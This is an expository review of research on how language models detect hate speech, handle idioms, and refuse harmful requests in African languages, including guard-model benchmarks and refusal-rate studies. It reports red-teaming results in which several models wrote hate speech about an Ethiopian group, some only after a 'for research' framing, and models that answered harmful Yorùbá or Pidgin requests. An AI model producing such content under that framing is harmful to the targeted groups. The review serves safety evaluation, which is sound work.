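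*Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) presents an Ethiopian benchmark that compares mixed and unmixed posts. The researchers collected comments on TikTok and YouTube videos by Ethiopian public figures who are frequent targets of abuse. They tested models on five groups of 1,000 comments, each half hateful: English only, English mixed with an Ethiopian language (most often Amharic), Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya.

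The ten models tested came from five families: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model labelled comments as hate or not hate, using a prompt with instructions in English followed by six solved examples in the comment's language. The table's counts for GPT-4o were calculated from its published precision and recall.

| Comments | Hateful ones GPT-4o flagged (of 500) | Harmless ones GPT-4o flagged (of 500) | GPT-4o accuracy | Best accuracy of any model |
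|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 432 | 54 | 87.8% | 90.5% (Qwen-14B) |
| English, mixed | 74 | 38 | 53.6% | 58.6% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Amharic | 107 | 103 | 50.4% | 53.2% (Mistral-13B) |
| Oromo | 44 | 34 | 51.0% | 51.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Tigrinya | 159 | 187 | 47.2% | 50.0% (Mistral-7B) |

The last column leaves out DeepSeek-7B and Llama 3 12B. The two models have the same scores as each other in English and Tigrinya, and each model's Amharic score is the other's Oromo score, so at least one set must be a copying error. Including them would raise the best accuracy in Amharic and Oromo only to 53.9%.

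GPT-4o missed 85% of the hateful comments that mixed English with another language, and its F1 fell from 87.63 on pure English to 24.18 on mixed-language comments. In Amharic, it flagged hateful and harmless comments at almost the same rate, so its labels were almost useless for telling them apart.

The F1 scores in the paper make some models look better than they were. Mistral-7B had the highest F1 in all three Ethiopian languages, but it reached its 67.29 in Amharic by flagging 986 of the 1,000 comments. Flagging all 1,000 would have given a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7, which is higher than Mistral-7B's F1 in Oromo and Tigrinya.

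GPT-4o may have done worse on mixed Amharic-English comments than on English ones because of its poor Amharic, since it also failed on comments written only in Amharic. Most models were slightly more accurate on mixed comments than on Amharic ones, presumably because they could use the English part. To measure the effect of mixing itself, researchers would need comments that mix two languages the model classifies well separately.

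Label errors probably explain only part of the gap. The team's agreement figures come from its earlier paper on the labelling scheme, *Resources for Annotating Hate Speech in Social Media Platforms Used in Ethiopia* (Ibrahim, Mulford and colleagues, 2024). Kappa was 0.39 for Amharic and 0.46 for English, with annotators counted as agreeing only if they chose the same target, type and nature of abuse. The English labels were not much more consistent, yet models matched them up to 90% of the time.

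The Tigrinya results are harder to explain. Qwen-7B classified only 36.5% of the comments correctly, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been reacting to something more common in the harmless comments. On *AfriHate*'s Tigrinya tweets, GPT-4o did much better than guessing, with a macro-F1 of 56.23 over three classes. The Ethiopian benchmark may therefore understate the models' ability in Tigrinya.

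Ibrahim and colleagues blame the failures of the largest open models on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on smaller hardware. The compressed Llama 3 70B found 489 of the 500 hateful comments in English but only one of the 500 in Tigrinya. The team did not test the uncompressed version, so compression is only one possible cause. The smaller, uncompressed models also did badly in Tigrinya.

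The researchers then tested whether five of the models would write hate speech about a specific group, such as Amhara women. All five did, though GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B complied only after the researchers said the request was for research. Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-1.8B complied at once. The paper gives one verdict per model and no success rate, and its sample outputs are all in English, so it provides little evidence about how well these models write hate speech in Amharic.

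### A friend, an insult and a greeting

A model can misclassify a word whose meaning varies by region. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" but can be an insult in southern Nigeria. Its spelling and grammar are the same in both uses, and a tweet rarely states where its writer comes from. A southerner who uses it as an insult is probably writing in English or Pidgin, so the insult would be one Hausa word in a mixed post. A model trained on the word only in Hausa text would mostly have examples of the friendly meaning. Muhammad and colleagues did not test any model on the word, so how often models get it wrong is unknown.

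Tonneau and colleagues found the opposite error. The common Hausa greeting *ya k-ke* (one letter masked here) means "How are you?", but its second word is spelled like an American slur against Jews. XLM-T gave tweets with this greeting very high hate scores after fine-tuning on American posts, but not after fine-tuning on Nigerian tweets. The labelled examples must have caused the difference, because everything else about the model was the same.

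A moderation system that made this mistake could send its reviewers hundreds of harmless greetings a day. About 1.2% of Nigerian tweets are in Hausa, which came to about 11,000 a day in 2023. If one in twenty contained the greeting, the system would raise 550 false alarms a day, compared with about 1,470 tweets a day that are actually hateful. The one-in-twenty rate is a guess, but greetings are common in any language. Identifying the language first would help with tweets written entirely in Hausa, but a Hausa greeting at the start of an English tweet could still cause the error.

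English phrases also acquire local meanings. In Kenya, people insult the Kisii as "night runners" and the Kamba as "tire thieves", according to Ombui and colleagues. A model with perfect English could miss both insults because neither phrase contains a slur or names the group.

### One Amharic proverb, step by step

Proverbs and idioms cause a similar problem, because a reader can know every word and still miss the meaning. *ProverbEval* (Azime, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) includes the Amharic proverb ልጅ አባቱን አይብ አጓቱን ይመስላል (*lij abatun, ayb aguatun yimeslal*).

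Translated word for word, the proverb is "child his-father cheese its-milk resembles", with a single verb at the end that applies to both halves. A fluent literal translation is "the son resembles his father, the cheese its milk". A model that stops there has translated the words correctly but missed the meaning. It also has to recognise the cheese as a comparison, because cheese takes its character from milk as a child does from a parent. The English equivalent is "the apple does not fall far from the tree".

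To judge whether the proverb is hostile, a model would also need to know whom it is about. The proverb is a compliment under a photo of a generous man's son, but under a photo of a convicted thief's son it implies, without any insulting words, that the son will steal too.

Models often translate figurative expressions literally. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti et al., 2026) checked 100 translations of Moroccan Arabic figurative expressions from each of three models. GPT-4.1 translated literally in 43 cases and shifted the meaning in 7. Atlas-Chat-9B translated literally in 41 and shifted the meaning in 27. A much smaller model, jais-family-590m, invented 59 translations and gave 18 literal ones. A toxicity filter that processes only the English translation can therefore miss an idiom.

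### Testing models on Ethiopian proverbs

*ProverbEval* covers Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya, English and Ge'ez, with about 380 to 500 proverbs per language in each task. In one task, the model chooses a proverb's correct meaning from four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. In the other two, it fills in a missing word or produces the proverb that fits a description.

GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 87% of the English proverbs, but for 59.5% of the Amharic ones when the options were in Amharic and 52.9% when they were in English. With a different set of prompts, the paper's figures for Amharic are 40.2% and 46.2%. Scores for the same model and proverbs therefore differed by up to 19 points depending on the set-up.

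The order of the options mattered even more for some models. Azime and colleagues ran the test with the correct answer always in position A, then always in position D, then in random order. The table shows percentage accuracy for Amharic proverbs with English options.

| Model | Correct answer always A | Random order | Correct answer always D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.9 | 27.0 | 9.9 |
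| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 33.9 | 13.7 |
| Aya-101 | 67.9 | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 52.9 | 45.6 |

A model that always answered A would score 100, 25 and 0 across the table. Llama 3 8B comes close to that pattern, so it probably understood few of the proverbs. Aya-101, an open model trained on many languages, did about as well as GPT-4o when the answer options were in random order, although it is much less capable overall. A benchmark that put most correct answers first would have ranked Gemma 2 9B far above both.

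### Yorùbá idioms in newer models

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi et al., 2026) reports the most recent idiom scores for a language south of the Sahara, Yorùbá. Its dataset covers 18 languages and includes 101 Yorùbá idioms. Native speakers wrote sentences using each idiom figuratively and, where possible, literally. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues for the same purpose, but its Yorùbá was almost unusable, and annotators had to rewrite nearly all of it. The models being tested then chose each phrase's meaning in context from four options.

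Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in Yorùbá and GPT-5.2 scored 52.2%. Seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, scored between 23% and 26%, about the same as guessing. Gemma 3 27B scored 80.2% in Egyptian Arabic and 81.3% in Kannada, an Indian language, so it could do the task in other languages that Almheiri and colleagues class as low-resource. Native speakers scored 96% on a tenth of the Yorùbá set.

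Gemini's 79.5% should be read with some caution, because a model that had memorised every idiom and ignored the context would score about 75%. Only a third of the Yorùbá idioms can also be meant literally, so about three quarters of the questions have a figurative answer. Gemini leans heavily towards figurative readings. Across all 18 languages, it answered 96.4% of the figurative questions correctly but only 50.8% of the literal ones. A moderation model with this bias might misjudge someone who means a phrase literally.

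For the weaker models, the main problem seems to be Yorùbá itself. Almheiri and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the English meaning of each idiom along with a dialogue that used it. The model scored 68% or more in each of the other 17 languages, but only 34% in Yorùbá. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's main results give the model a lower overall score on this task. Teaching such a model a list of idioms would probably help little until it reads Yorùbá better.

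None of these tests covers Igbo, Hausa or Swahili. The largest new proverb benchmark, *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026), contains 39,838 proverbs in 30 language varieties, but the only African varieties are the Arabic ones spoken in six North African countries.

None of these tests measures how well models recognise idioms used to attack people. Almheiri and colleagues screened out offensive content, and Azime and colleagues removed proverbs with gender or racial stereotypes. Those choices were sensible for testing language understanding, but they removed the sayings a hate speech detector most needs to recognise.

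## Refusals and safety filters in African languages

Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure how often their five chat models refused to write hate speech, but several studies from 2026 count refusals in African languages. These studies cover two defences that developers often use together.

Safety training uses examples of good answers and people's choices between pairs of answers to teach a model to decline harmful requests. A guard model is a separate program, usually a language model itself, that labels each request or answer safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones.

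Refusal training and safety filters both rely mostly on English examples, so in a language such as Hausa they depend on cross-lingual transfer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, most of which attribute weak transfer to uneven pretraining, since safety training helps little in a language the model has barely learned. Many guard models, which serve as safety filters, also work from a fixed list of harms that reflects Western laws and policies. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examines 27 safety benchmarks and finds that only 7 focus on low-resource languages, so developers can easily overlook these failures.

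### Following written rules in ten languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) tests whether filters can apply rules written for a particular country. Health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals, 155 in all, wrote questions in English on sensitive subjects in six African countries. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in the professional's country. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, one in which the chatbot follows every rule and one in which it breaks at least one. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, isiXhosa, Yorùbá and isiZulu. The filter has to identify the conversations in which the chatbot breaks a rule.

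The table shows F1 scores for eight of the 15 models, which date from 2024 and 2025. "Fixed list" means a guard model with built-in harm categories, and "reads rules" means one that accepts new rules in its prompt.

| Model | Type | All in English | Rules in English, conversation in African language | All in African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Guard, fixed list | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
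| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard, fixed list | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Guard, fixed list, multilingual | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Guard, reads rules | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| gpt-oss 20B | General | 98.48 | 81.36 | 75.36 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Guard, reads rules | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| gpt-oss 120B | General | 94.24 | 80.25 | 64.61 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | General | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |

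The team made the conversations in pairs, so about half should break a rule. If F1 measures how well a filter finds those, a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67. PolyGuard scored below that in all three settings, so its steady scores are not a sign of good transfer. NeMoGuard's 1.41 means that it found only about one in a hundred of the conversations that broke the rules. But it was already failing in English, probably because it checks for its own list of harms and not for breaches of the rules in the test. Its collapse therefore gives little idea of how a filter suited to the task would transfer.

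Abdullahi and colleagues found that general models did better than models built for safety, which they call a "specialization paradox." With everything in an African language, the seven general models averaged 73.1 and the eight guard models 51.8. The fixed-list filters account for much of that difference. The three guard models that take rules as input averaged 68.5, and the best of them, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, beat every general model except DeepSeek 3.1, which is more than thirty times its size.

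The two gpt-oss pairs allow a more direct comparison, because each guard model is a safety-tuned version of the general one. Safety tuning raised the score by 2.9 points at 20 billion parameters and lowered it by 12.7 points at 120 billion. The paper suggests that the larger model became too closely fitted to English patterns of harm, but no experiment tests this. These two opposite results do not support a general rule about safety tuning.

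Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. Developers could therefore write the rules in English whatever language their users speak. Some of the benefit may come from avoiding badly translated rules. The team dropped every pair of rules and conversation with a low translation score, which left all 435 Swahili pairs in the test set but only 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. In the paper's comparison by language, selected models misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations and 44% of the Nyanja ones, but the Nyanja figure is based on very few conversations.

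### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

A filter can look competent just by flagging sensitive subjects. To guard against this, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) includes two harmless and two harmful requests about each situation. The Grok 3 model wrote the situations and requests in English for particular African countries. Native speakers then labelled them and corrected machine translations into ten languages. Each language has about 1,000 test requests.

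Nearly half the guard models scored 53.1% or less at labelling these requests safe or unsafe, compared with about 50% for guessing. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly let harmful requests through, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. Commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds, though DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

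Identifying which of ten kinds of harm a request involved was much harder. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, both newer than any model in *UbuntuGuard*, averaged only 54% across the categories in African languages. No model scored above 17% on "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal. Language is only part of the difficulty, and the boundaries between the categories are evidently hard to learn in any language. Sunflower, a model adapted to African languages, scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages.

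### The English refusal signal inside the models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models to see whether harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili have the same effect as harmful questions in English. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Earlier research had linked refusals to movement of the hidden state in one particular direction. The method has four steps:

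1. Give the model safe and harmful English questions, and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the average for the safe questions from the average for the harmful ones. The result is the English refusal direction, E.
3. Do the same with safe and harmful questions in Hausa (or another language) to get H.
4. Calculate how much of E is present in H:

retained signal = (H · E) ÷ (E · E) × 100%

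The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the products. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with E = (4, 0) and H = (0.4, 3). Then H · E is 1.6 and E · E is 16, so the retained signal is 1.6/16, or 10%. In this example, the model distinguishes harmful from safe Hausa questions quite strongly, but mostly in a direction unrelated to refusal in English.

The table shows the percentage of signal retained at layer 16, near the middle of these models. The first figure in each cell is for questions translated from English, and the second is for versions that native speakers rewrote to suit local life.

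| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −7.4 / −7.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. Rewriting the questions changed the figures by about three points at most, so language mattered much more than wording. But the rewritten questions may be a weak test of local expression, because most of them also began as English questions. The requests in *UbuntuGuard* and *AfriGuard* began in English too, so none of these tests shows how models respond to a request that a speaker composed from scratch around a local proverb or insult.

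Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the questions but fail to connect that understanding to refusal. In one case they describe, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili question in fluent Swahili, which looks like understanding without refusal. But the native speakers who read the models' answers also found repeated text, sudden switches of language and corrupted Amharic script. A model that could not understand a question would also show little of the English signal, so these measurements cannot distinguish the two explanations. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

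The team also estimated that the models had an average 1.05% chance of beginning with a standard refusal phrase for translated questions and 1.15% for rewritten ones. The chance of refusal did not consistently rise with the amount of the internal signal a language retained, which suggests that the signal did not determine refusals. Hausa retained almost none of the signal but had the highest chance, at nearly 4%, while Swahili had about 0.2%.

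There is also evidence that several languages share a refusal direction. According to Lemofouet and colleagues' review, Wang and colleagues found this for languages in which models had received safety training. The small models in Oppong and colleagues' experiment had no explicit safety training in African languages, so both results can be right.

### Why the same failure can score 0% or 100%

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals directly by giving six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 400 harmful requests in English, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin. The requests covered hate and abuse, dangerous instructions, political manipulation, and ethnic and other stereotypes. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 120 answers from each model in each language. They judged whether an answer was harmful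 separately from whether the model had understood the request. The table's figures are percentages of answers.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yorùbá | Harmful, Yorùbá | Understood, Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 55 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 1 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Aya-101 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 28 |

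Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the time in English and 55% in Yorùbá. The other five models refused between 5% and 47% of the time in English and almost never in Yorùbá. The paper's abstract contrasts refusal rates of up to 69% in English with rates as low as 0% in Yorùbá, but those two figures come from different models. With 120 answers per model, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

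A model may rarely refuse harmful requests because its safety training fails or because it doesn't understand them. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yorùbá requests and gave a harmful answer to 41% of them, compared with 18% in English, so its safety training evidently did not carry over. Qwen3 32B also refused almost nothing, but only 1% of its answers were harmful, a lower rate than Gemini's. It understood only 8% of the requests, and irrelevant replies usually do no harm.

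*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) counted this kind of failure as refusal. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B 500 harmful requests in Hausa, and an automatic judge labelled every answer safe, which gave the model a refusal rate of 100%. But the judge rated the language of 96.2% of the answers as low quality, and the researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the request at all. By this method, Qwen3 32B's Yorùbá answers would have had a refusal rate of about 99%, whereas Anyanwu and colleagues, who counted only explicit refusals, reported 1%.

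The Hausa study also included 200 harmless questions. Qwen2.5 7B got a helpfulness score of only 25.6% on them, with partly helpful answers counting half. A model that does this badly on harmless questions probably isn't recognising harm when it avoids answering a harmful one.

### Scoring harm and comprehension separately

Answers to harmful requests fall into four groups, only one of which is evidence that a model is safe.

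| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model understood the request | Evidence of safety | Safety failure |
| The model did not understand it | No evidence of safety | Harm by accident, for example by repeating an abusive request |

In Yorùbá, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of requests but understood only 8%, so at least 3% fall in the bottom-right group, where the model gave a harmful answer without understanding the request. The annotators noticed that it sometimes repeated the request word for word, which may explain some of these answers.

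Anyanwu and colleagues publish totals for harm and for comprehension, but not for each combination of the two. The totals still limit the share of answers that were harmless and also showed comprehension. That share can be no larger than the smaller of the comprehension and harmless shares, and no smaller than the comprehension share minus the harmful share. For Gemini 2.0 Flash in Yorùbá, it is between 86% and 92%. For GPT-4o mini it is between 31% and 59%, and for Qwen3 32B it is only 7% or 8%, although 99% of Qwen3's answers were harmless.

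Comprehension scores can mislead too. Annotators marked GPT-4o mini as understanding 50% of the English requests and 72% of the Yorùbá ones, which cannot reflect its real ability. It refused 47% of the English requests, and a bare refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request, so the annotators probably marked many of its refusals as not understood. The models that refused almost nothing in Yorùbá do not have this problem.

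In Nigerian Pidgin, most models refused nearly as often as in English, presumably because the two languages share so much vocabulary. Llama 3.3 70B refused 38% of requests in English and 36% in Pidgin, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 16% to 31%. In Pidgin, requests for stereotypes about ethnic and other groups drew harmful answers more often than any other kind of request, 44% of the time across the six models.

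### Swahili and the models of 2026

The gap looks smaller in Swahili, which has more training text than the other languages here. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and government bodies from several countries, including Singapore and Kenya. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, and people judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. Every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English result. Irrelevant answers should fail this test, so comprehension failures are unlikely to have inflated the scores much. But gibberish and invented content were more common in Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, and some Swahili answers opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful content. Each language had only one full run and few annotators.

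*AfriGuard* provides more recent results for ten African languages. An automatic judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored from 0 to 100 how well the models handled harmful and harmless requests and, separately, the quality of their language. It did not count an answer as safe just for being incoherent. Azime and colleagues frequently found answers that avoided harm only because they were poor, which they call "incidental non-assistance".

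| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, handled these requests almost as safely in African languages as in English. The judge comes from the same company and may favour Luna's style, though native speakers who checked a sample of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yorùbá agreed with at least 87% of them. Smaller open models, which developers can run cheaply on their own computers, are still much less safe in African languages than in English.

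The two commercial models now have a wider gap in language quality than in safety. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost about 5 points on safety and 24 on language quality. A good refusal explains the problem or suggests a safer alternative, but it is much less useful to a reader who cannot understand the explanation.

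## Experiments that change the training data or the source language

Researchers can't tell from a finished model's scores why it does worse in African languages, so some take an open model, change only the text or the language they train it on, and measure the difference. In transfer experiments, they train the model on labelled examples in one language, called the source language, and test it in another, called the target language.

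### Which language to transfer from

English is the usual source language because it has the most labelled data. Adelani, Neubig and colleagues (2022), in *MasakhaNER 2.0*, tested whether it is a good choice. Native speakers marked names in news text in 20 African languages. The researchers fine-tuned mDeBERTaV3, a model pretrained on 100 languages, to find the names of people, places and organisations. They trained a separate version on each of 42 source languages and tested it on the 20 African languages without further training.

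| Training data | Average F1, 20 languages |
|---|---|
| English | 56.9 |
| Best single source language for each target | 71.3 |
| Two best source languages together | 73.1 |
| The target language itself | 87.3 |

A developer could not expect the full 14-point advantage over English, because finding the best source language requires labelled test data in the target language. Adelani and colleagues also trained a program to predict the best source language from features such as geographical distance and grammatical similarity. The program's first choice averaged 64.2, about 7 points better than English.

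An African source language is not automatically better than English. African sources averaged 57.3, almost the same as English, and ranged from 41 for Ghomálá', a Cameroonian language, to 64 for Shona.

Geographical distance and shared names were the best predictors of a good source language. News from one country mentions the same politicians and cities in every language, so a model that learned them from Hausa text can recognise them in Yorùbá. The size of the source dataset was not among the best predictors. Swahili was an exception because it did best with German or Arabic, but the choice hardly mattered, since German gave 88.7 and English 87.9.

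Three southern African languages account for nearly half of the best source languages' total advantage over English. In isiXhosa, a model trained on English scored 24.5 and one trained on isiZulu scored 83.7. The gaps for Shona and isiZulu were about 40 and 37 points. These languages put the capital letter of a name after its prefix, as in *isiZulu*. Adelani and colleagues suggest that models trained on other languages rely too much on capitals at the start of words. If so, a spelling convention was enough to make transfer much worse, although they did not test this by changing the capitals. In the other 17 languages, the best source beat English by about 9 points on average.

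A few hours of labelling in the target language can replace a good source language. Models scored below 50 with 100 labelled sentences, which take about half an hour to label, and above 75 with 500, which take two and a half hours. The higher scores were usually close to what the best source language gave with no target-language data.

### Transferring grammar

Finding names depends heavily on shared vocabulary, so grammar is a useful second test. In *AfriSUD*, Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026) had native speakers analyse the grammar of sentences in nine African languages. A program called a dependency parser does this task by linking each word to the word it depends on and labelling the link, for example as subject or object. The researchers fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, the model that did well on *AfriHate*, on one of seven source languages at a time and tested it on all nine languages.

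Nigerian Pidgin had the best average score of any source language once the team had added an older Pidgin collection to its training set. With Pidgin as the source, the model got both link and label right for 41.8% of words, compared with 28.7% for English. But that average includes a test on Pidgin itself and a strange result in Wolof, where adding the older Pidgin collection raised the score from 16.8% to 62.8%. Extra Pidgin sentences should not teach a model Wolof, so some Wolof data may have been included in the training set by mistake.

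A fairer comparison uses only the seven target languages that were never used as source languages: Efik, Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Runyankore, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yorùbá. The averages below are calculated from the paper's scores for each language.

| Source language | Correct link (%) | Correct link and label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 60.4 | 34.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin, enlarged | 58.7 | 34.2 |
| Romanian | 58.6 | 34.2 |
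| French | 58.3 | 33.9 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 56.6 | 31.5 |
| Afrikaans | 54.4 | 30.8 |
| English | 53.8 | 29.1 |
| Wolof, enlarged | 49.6 | 26.5 |
| Wolof | 40.5 | 20.8 |

English is again a poor default, but African source languages no longer have an advantage. Arabic and Romanian did as well as enlarged Pidgin, and Wolof was worst. The scores for links are more reliable than those for labels, because the annotation teams used labels differently. The Swahili team used a catch-all label for 187 of every 1,000 words, while the Yorùbá team never used it. A model trained on one team's labels loses points on another team's data even when it analyzes the sentence correctly.

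All these sources did far worse than training in the target language, which gave the same model an average of 73.9% over the nine languages. Buzaaba and colleagues also prompted commercial models. With no solved examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 42.4% of links and labels right and GPT-5.2 got 16.5%. With five examples, they got 59.2% and 52.5%. Stanza, a much smaller program trained on about 325 to 1,040 sentences per language, got 77.5%.

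Some of the commercial models' errors come from unfamiliar labels, as with hate and abuse in *AfriHate*. Without examples, Gemini never gave the correct label to a chain of verbs that share a subject, though it found the right link in 46% of cases. Other errors come from the languages themselves. Even with five examples, Gemini scored 41.9% in isiXhosa and Efik, compared with 77.4% in Wolof. The collection has no English test, so these scores don't show how far the models fall below their English level.

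### Adding text in African languages

Changing the source language makes better use of what a model already knows, while continued pretraining gives it more of the target language to learn from. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied continued pretraining to six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and three of Qwen 3. Each model trained on about 25 billion tokens, including about 18.5 billion of web text in 20 African languages.

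Most of these languages did not have enough text to fill their share. Yorùbá had only 258 million tokens, so the team used them four times. They also included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, because models often lose older abilities when they train on new text (catastrophic forgetting).

To find the best mixture, they trained Gemma 3 on several versions. The table shows the 12-billion-parameter model's average scores in the African languages. The translation score comes from a program that rates translation quality, so it is not comparable with BLEU or chrF++.

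| Text added | Translation | Mathematics | General knowledge | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Web text only | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Web text, computer code, mathematics and GPT-4.1 translations | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

Web text alone greatly improved translation but slightly lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge. Adding a billion tokens each of code and mathematics, and a much smaller amount of text translated into African languages by GPT-4.1, reversed those losses. On the 4-billion-parameter model, code and mathematics alone raised the mathematics score from 10.7 to 14.7, and the translated text added only another 0.1. Sentence pairs from an older translation collection helped the small model slightly but mostly hurt the larger one. Yu and colleagues suspect that larger models are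 more sensitive to noisy data.

The team then trained every model on the chosen mixture. The African scores below are averages over the seven AfroBench-Lite tasks, and the English scores come from a similar set.

| Model | African languages, before | After | English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
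| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of base model matters more than the mixture of texts, although they conclude that the mixture matters most. With the same mixture, the models scored between 47.9 and 63.6. Varying the mixture changed Gemma 3 12B's score by about 7 points in mathematics and less than 3 in the other tasks.

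The Qwen models started with almost no ability in most of these languages but were strong in English. After the extra training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen overtook Gemma 3 27B, a model nearly twice its size that had started far ahead. Its mathematics score rose from 16.6 to 45.0, though few African-language web pages teach mathematics. The model probably used ability it had acquired in other languages but could not apply until it could read the questions. English-centric training can evidently be a good foundation if the model is also trained on enough text in the target language.

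Gemma 3 12B, which already knew the languages fairly well, improved mainly at translation, where its score rose from 44.1 to 65.0 in the final comparison. Its reading comprehension did not change, and its score for classifying texts by topic fell from 79.2 to 75.1. Extra web text therefore does not guarantee better classification, the kind of task a toxicity filter performs.

The gains also depended on how well a model already handled each language. Averaged over the tasks, Gemma 3 12B gained 13.1 points in Oromo and 11.0 in Yorùbá, but only 0.9 in Amharic, and it lost 0.5 in Swahili. Qwen 3 14B gained between 14 and 34 points in every language, with the smallest gain in Swahili.

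### Languages left out of the training text

A further experiment with Qwen 3.5 4B gives the clearest evidence that missing text causes low scores. Yu and colleagues first trained the model on the 20 African languages, then added text in 30 more and trained it again. The benchmark covers five of the added languages: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof.

| Training | Original 20 languages | Newly added languages |
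|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| 20 African languages | 57.1 | 32.0 |
| The same, with five times as much code and mathematics | 58.3 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus 30 more African languages | 58.3 | 48.6 |

Training on billions of tokens in 20 African languages did not improve scores in Twi or Wolof. Adding text in the languages themselves raised the average score by 16.6 points without lowering scores in the original 20. This is stronger evidence than the correlations between web text and scores that Azime and colleagues reported, because here the researchers changed the amount of text and kept the model the same. If they also kept its tokenizer, as is usual in continued pretraining, then an English-centric tokenizer does not prevent large gains, though it may limit them.

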